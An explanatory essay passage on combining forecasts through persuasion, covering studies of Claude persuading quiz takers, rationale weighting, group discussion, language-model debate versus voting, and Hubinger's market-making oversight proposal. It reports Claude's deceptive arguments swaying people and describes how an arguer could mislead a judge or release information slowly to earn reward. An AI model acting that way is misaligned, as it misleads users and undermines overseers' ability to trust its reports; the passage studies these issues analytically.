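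Quiz takers became warier of Claude. Its advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question, mostly because deceptive arguments lost their effect. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Claude argued against, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They did not become less likely to follow human persuaders in the same situation. A reader who sees only one rationale from a stranger cannot learn this way.

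Liu, Salvi and colleagues also examined five features of the messages that might explain Claude's success. When they tested the features together, only the use of words that express complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", helped to explain Claude's lead. Claude used more of these words, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used more of them. In the tournament, extreme confidence accompanied worse forecasts and readers hardly marked it down, so confident wording may make a forecast more persuasive without making it more accurate. The quiz analysis only counted words, however, and the certain-sounding ones may stand in for something else about how Claude argued.

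## Using persuasion to combine forecasts

A decision-maker with several forecasts of the same event usually needs a single number. The simplest choices are the mean and the median, but neither uses the forecasters' rationales. Persuasion can affect the result in three ways. The decision-maker can give more weight to forecasts with convincing rationales, or drop those with poor ones. The forecasters can read each other's rationales and revise their numbers. Or a judge can read the competing cases and state a probability. All of these take extra work, so they are worth using only if the result is more accurate than the mean or median of the original forecasts.

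### Giving a convincing forecast more weight

Suppose five people forecast an event at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and the most convincing rationale comes with the 0.8. The mean is 0.40 and the median is 0.30. If the decision-maker gives the 0.8 half of the weight and splits the rest equally, the combined forecast is

$$0.5\times0.8+0.125\times(0.2+0.3+0.3+0.4)=0.55$$

If the true probability is $q$, a forecast $f$ has an expected Brier score of

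$$(f-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The second term is the same for every forecast, so the best forecast is the one closest to $q$. The weighted forecast beats the mean only if $q$ is above 0.475, halfway between 0.40 and 0.55. It beats the median if $q$ is above 0.425.

| True probability | Median (0.30) | Mean (0.40) | Weighted (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| 0.475 | 0.280 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
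| 0.8 | 0.410 | 0.320 | 0.223 |

The decision-maker doesn't know $q$, but can estimate the probability $\pi$ that the outlier knows something the others don't. Suppose $q$ equals the outlier's forecast of 0.8 if the outlier is informed, and otherwise equals 0.3, the average of the other four forecasts. The best forecast is then $0.3+0.5\pi$, which is the same as giving the outlier a weight of $\pi$. The plain mean gives each person a weight of one fifth, so it is the best choice if $\pi$ is 20%. Giving the outlier half the weight is best if $\pi$ is 50%, and is better than the plain mean if $\pi$ is above 35%.

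If the chance was 20% before reading the rationale, raising it above 35% requires a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. In the geopolitical tournament, the better-rated of two rationales accompanied the more accurate forecast about 52% of the time, a ratio of only 1.1. That ratio would raise the chance from 20% to 22% and the best forecast from 0.40 to 0.41. The tournament figure comes from comparing random pairs of rationales, not informed and uninformed outliers, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a decision-maker who gives half the weight to the best-written case is probably overreacting.

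### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasters often read the same news. Suppose everyone starts from a base rate of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Four of five forecasters see a poll that triples the odds, and each says 43%. The fifth hasn't seen the poll but knows an unrelated fact that cuts the odds to a third, and says 8%. Someone who knew both would say 20%, because the two changes cancel out.

The mean of the five forecasts is 36% and the median is 43%, because both count the poll four times and the other fact once. Giving more weight to forecasts with convincing rationales makes this overcounting worse if readers prefer rationales that cite polls.

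Letting the forecasters read each other's rationales can correct the mistake or make it worse. If all five notice that four rationales describe one poll, they can all reach 20%. But the fifth forecaster might treat the four rationales as separate evidence, triple the odds four times, and move from 8% to 87%. A reader who counts the same evidence repeatedly can end up above every original forecast, which a plain average can't do. The forecasts alone don't show that the forecasters share a source, so the rationales are valuable here even to a reader who can't tell which is best.

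### Choosing forecasters by their rationales

Karvetski and colleagues tested whether their composite score, which combines sixty reasoning patterns in a rationale, could improve a crowd forecast. For each question that received at least thirty forecasts within two weeks of opening, they took the first thirty. They ranked these by various measures, kept the top twenty or the top ten, and compared the mean and median of that subset with those of all thirty.

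The clearest gains came from choosing people with a good record in the previous season or a high composite score averaged over all their rationales. Older text measures, also averaged for each person, helped in several comparisons. Choosing forecasts by the score of the accompanying rationale helped inconsistently, and did little when the researchers used the median. Yet that score was the best available predictor of a single forecast's accuracy.

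The score mainly helps identify weak forecasts, and a median already limits their influence. If the 0.8 in the example above came with a poor rationale, dropping it would lower the mean from 0.40 to 0.30 but leave the median at 0.30. The median of all thirty forecasts was generally more accurate than the mean, so it was harder to improve on.

The researchers repeated the test with different requirements for how active a forecaster had to be. Excluding people who had forecast on very few questions generally made the crowd more accurate, but a stricter requirement made little further difference. Past accuracy and the averaged composite typically gave the largest gains under all the requirements. The gain from the single-rationale score was statistically significant under only some requirements.

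These results have two limitations. The averaged composite used rationales from the whole season, including some written after the question at hand, so a decision-maker couldn't have calculated it when the forecasts came in. The main analysis also made 24 comparisons with the full crowd, of which about one would look significant by chance.

The test also used a statistical score instead of readers' ratings, so it doesn't show how well persuasion would work. Selecting by the tournament's ratings would probably have helped even less, since they were the weaker predictor. This might not hold for the 2025 experiment, where readers did better.

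### Small groups that talk first

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with a live audience of 5,180 people. A speaker asked eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and everyone wrote down their estimates. The audience then formed groups of five, which discussed four of the questions and had one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

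Averaging the first estimates of the whole audience cut the error by 52% compared with a typical individual. In the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete data, the average of four group answers reached through discussion had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. One or two group answers were no better than the separate estimates of the same five or ten people, so the advantage came from combining several groups.

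Making a second estimate doesn't by itself explain the improvement. On the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging people's second estimates instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%.

Discussion made people within a group agree more, which normally makes a crowd less useful because its members' errors overlap. But the groups' answers also moved further apart, and they were less biased than the average of their members' first estimates. Combining separate groups therefore kept much of the variety that discussion removed within each group. When Navajas and colleagues averaged revised estimates from people in different groups, the error was 26% lower on average than when they averaged those from whole groups of five.

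The groups also did better than seven simple rules for combining their members' first estimates, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. In a second experiment with 100 people, participants said they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments and reasoning together, and rated this description 7.7 out of 10. But they also gave 6 to 7 out of 10 to following whoever sounded most confident. The experiment can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of confident people who happened to be right.

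The p-values in this study are extremely small because the audience was large, but the groups discussed only four questions. Each question also had an answer that someone in the group might have known or worked out, which isn't true of next year's election.

### Experts who hardly moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) much longer to persuade each other. They first forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams. The two groups still disagreed at the end. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

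The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk worked together to find the source of their disagreement. According to *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024), a post from the forecasting company FutureSearch, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions. The sceptics' estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was still about 20%.

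With positions this far apart, the averaging method affects the combined forecast far more than the persuasion did. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, and it would have been almost the same if the sceptics had stayed at 0.1%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%.

A small change doesn't prove that the participants were stubborn. The post suggests that the sceptics may already have known the arguments and correctly judged them to be weak. It adds that even experienced forecasters have seen too few rare events resolve to learn to tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. It recommends that forecasters argue from explicit models whose assumptions others can change, and predicts, without a test, that the two sides would have moved closer if they had done so.

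The collaboration produced a list of cruxes, which are shorter-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates. The researchers rated each crux by how much a person expected to learn about the main question from the answer, and by how far two people expected their estimates to converge once they knew it. A crux can score well on the first measure and badly on the second if the answer would move both people's estimates in the same direction.

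The main questions can't resolve until 2100, but some of the tournament's short-term questions have. In July 2025, AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups had thought this unlikely to happen by the end of 2025, with superforecasters giving it about a 2% chance and experts about 9%. When the institute scored the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, neither group was clearly more accurate overall, and forecasters' accuracy had little relation to how much long-term risk they expected. The outcomes so far therefore don't show which side should have moved toward the other's view.

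### Discussion that adds no information

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, explain mathematically why discussion among language models may not help. In their model, each participant's belief is a count of votes for each possible answer. A participant with 3 votes for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the correct answer 60% of the time. After each round, each participant adds everyone's answers to its own count.

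Suppose five participants all start with counts of 3 and 2. On average, three of their five answers will be correct, so the expected new counts are 6 and 4, and the expected belief in the correct answer is still 60%. In a particular discussion, a participant's belief may rise to 80% or fall to 30%. The belief is a martingale, which means that its expected value after an update equals its current value. This holds as long as the participants whose answers someone reads have, on average, the same belief in the correct answer as the reader.

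Although average belief stays the same, discussion can make the combined answer worse. Before the discussion, a majority vote among the five participants is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, they all share one belief, which may have moved in the wrong direction, and the vote is right 66.7% of the time. The squared error of their average belief rises from 0.160 to 0.172. The participants treat each other's guesses as new evidence when nobody has any new information, which is the same mistake as counting one poll several times.

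Choi and colleagues compared voting and discussion on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a model. The table shows average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

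Most of Qwen's loss in accuracy after two rounds came from simple arithmetic, where the vote without discussion was right 99% of the time and the vote after discussion 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods were about equal. For Llama, voting without discussion was still more accurate when arithmetic was left out. The average accuracy of the individual copies barely changed from round to round, as the theory predicts.

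The theory assumes that participants count how many others gave each answer and ignore their reasons, so being correct doesn't make an answer more persuasive. Supporters of debate reject this assumption. The result shows that discussion is useless if good arguments have no special effect, but it can't show whether they do.

When the researchers used the answer key to stop copies from abandoning correct answers, average accuracy rose to about 83%. Without the key, they told copies to keep any answer that matched the majority. Accuracy reached about 76% after two rounds, which was better than ordinary discussion but no better than a vote without discussion.

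Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add the missing element, which they call private critique. After reading the others, a participant also adds votes based on its own assessment of their reasoning. If $p$ is its belief in the correct answer, the expected belief after the next round is

$$p+\frac{\delta}{S+C}$$

where $S$ is the number of votes the participant already has and $C$ is the number it adds in the round. The quantity $\delta$ measures how much more support the critique gives the correct answer than the participant's existing belief would. In the example above, suppose the critique adds one vote and puts 0.9 of it on the correct answer instead of 0.6. Then $\delta$ is 0.3, and the expected belief rises from 60% to 62.7%. If the critique favours wrong answers, $\delta$ is negative and discussion does harm.

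The gains shrink with each round because $S$ keeps growing. The participants' answers also become more alike, which makes a vote among them less useful, as with a panel of similar judges. Liu, Chen and colleagues think this is why discussions among models often help for a round or two and then stop helping. They trained models to choose between conflicting solutions to mathematics problems, rewarding them for correct answers, and report that discussion then worked better. Forecasters could in principle train on resolved questions in the same way, but the feedback would be much noisier.

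### Model forecasters that read each other

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested discussion on 202 yes-or-no forecasting questions from a tournament run by the platform Metaculus, whereas the experiments with voting used questions that already had answers. In groups of three, models each wrote a forecast and their reasoning, read all three, and forecast again. The study compared each group's median forecast before and after this exchange. A group contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or three copies of one of them. Its members either all had the same background information or each had a different part of it.

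The score was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score a lot.

| Group | Information | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
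| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Discussion reduced the log loss of the mixed groups by about 4% but didn't help the copies. This fits the idea that a forecaster benefits from others only if they have something it lacks. But the evidence is weak, because the one significant result wouldn't remain significant after a standard correction for four tests. The experiment also had no condition in which models reconsidered their forecasts without seeing other models' forecasts, so part of the small gain might come from reconsidering alone.

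The researchers had expected discussion to help most when each model had different information. It didn't, but the background information made the models' forecasts no better even when they worked alone. The models therefore had nothing useful to share, and the experiment couldn't test whether discussion helps forecasters pool evidence.

### Asking a judge for the probability

A decision-maker could have one forecaster argue that an event will happen and another argue that it won't, then ask a judge for a probability instead of averaging the forecasts. How well this works depends on how accurate the judge is and how much the arguments change the judge's probability.

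Consider events for which the mean forecast is 0.40 and which do happen 40% of the time. The mean has an expected Brier score of 0.24. Suppose the judge says 0.8 when the case for the event is more convincing and 0.2 otherwise, and sides with what actually happens in a share $\alpha$ of cases. The judge's expected score is then

$$0.04\alpha+0.64(1-\alpha)=0.64-0.6\alpha$$

which beats the mean only if $\alpha$ is above two thirds. A judge who was right 76% of the time, like the model judges in the hidden-story debates, would score 0.18. A judge who was right 52% of the time would score 0.33, much worse than ignoring the arguments. If that second judge knew how unreliable they were, they would say about 0.42 or 0.38 and do almost exactly as well as the mean.

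The 76% figure came from debates in which quotations from a hidden text could settle the question, but no such text exists for a future event. A decision-maker would have to measure the judge's accuracy on resolved forecasts before knowing how much to trust the verdict.

Combining verdicts from several judges may help if the judges are human. Carro and colleagues tried several ways of doing this in the debates about unfamiliar technology. Weighted voting worked best for human judges, raising accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. For model judges, neither voting nor discussion significantly improved the group's accuracy, even with more judges. The judges were assessing established facts, so the gain might not carry over to estimating probabilities of future events.

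### Rewarding an arguer for moving a prediction

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes a procedure that combines persuasion and forecasting more directly. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a human judge will believe about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the arguer, looks for an argument that will make the judge believe something as different as possible from that forecast. The predictor then revises its forecast, and the two repeat these steps until the forecast settles. If $p_t$ is the forecast before an argument and $p_{t+1}$ the forecast after it, the arguer's reward can be written as

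$$|p_{t+1}-p_t|$$

The predictor does well if its forecasts match the judge's final belief. The name comes from financial markets, where a market maker quotes a price and a trader profits by knowing something that will change it.

The procedure is meant to discourage arguments that work only until someone answers them. Suppose the predictor's forecast is 0.3, and the arguer finds a misleading argument that would move the judge's estimate to 0.7. If the predictor can anticipate a rebuttal that would bring the estimate back to 0.3, its forecast should stay at 0.3, and the arguer gets no reward. When no argument can move the forecast, it should reflect everything that would change the judge's mind.

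But the target is still the judge's belief. If the judge finds a false argument more convincing than every possible reply, the predictor earns more reward by forecasting the judge's false belief than by forecasting the truth. More rounds don't help, since the judge's final belief stays wrong. In a debate about an event with a known outcome, an experimenter can at least discover the error afterwards.

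The arguer may also have an incentive to reveal information slowly. Suppose 70 of 100 coins show heads, and a judge who can look at one coin per round assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. If the arguer reveals ten coins at random and seven are heads, the judge will estimate that there are 52 heads in total. A predictor that anticipates this estimate will output 52, even if it can see all 100 coins. Each revealed coin moves the judge's estimate by half a head, so an arguer that reveals coins one at a time keeps earning rewards. The arguer can't reveal everything at once, and a predictor that started from the true answer, 70, would be penalised.

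A judge could handle larger problems by trusting the predictor's answers to smaller ones. To check the sum of a long list, for example, the judge could add the predicted sums of its two halves. If the predictor's total didn't match, the arguer would profit by pointing that out. This works when every claim rests on simpler claims that the judge can eventually check. Otherwise the support can become circular, with the predictor using "2 + 5 = 8" to justify "8 − 5 = 2" and vice versa. Many forecasts, such as the chance of a war, have no obvious breakdown into simpler questions.

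In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version with 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Each model played both predictor and arguer, without training for either role. It stopped after ten judgements, or earlier if its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers compared the accuracy of its first and last answers.

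Accuracy rose in most cases but fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set. The GPT models gained 2.7 points on questions about common misconceptions and lost 1.0 on questions about justice. The Llama models gained 5.0 points on the misconception questions, but nearly all of that came from the largest model, which gained 17 points.

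Gho and colleagues had no human judge, so the predictor revised its own answer instead of forecasting someone else's belief. They also didn't compare the procedure with simply asking a model to reconsider several times. The stopping rule is also loose, because a model that gave probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 would count as settled even though its answer had changed from no to yes.
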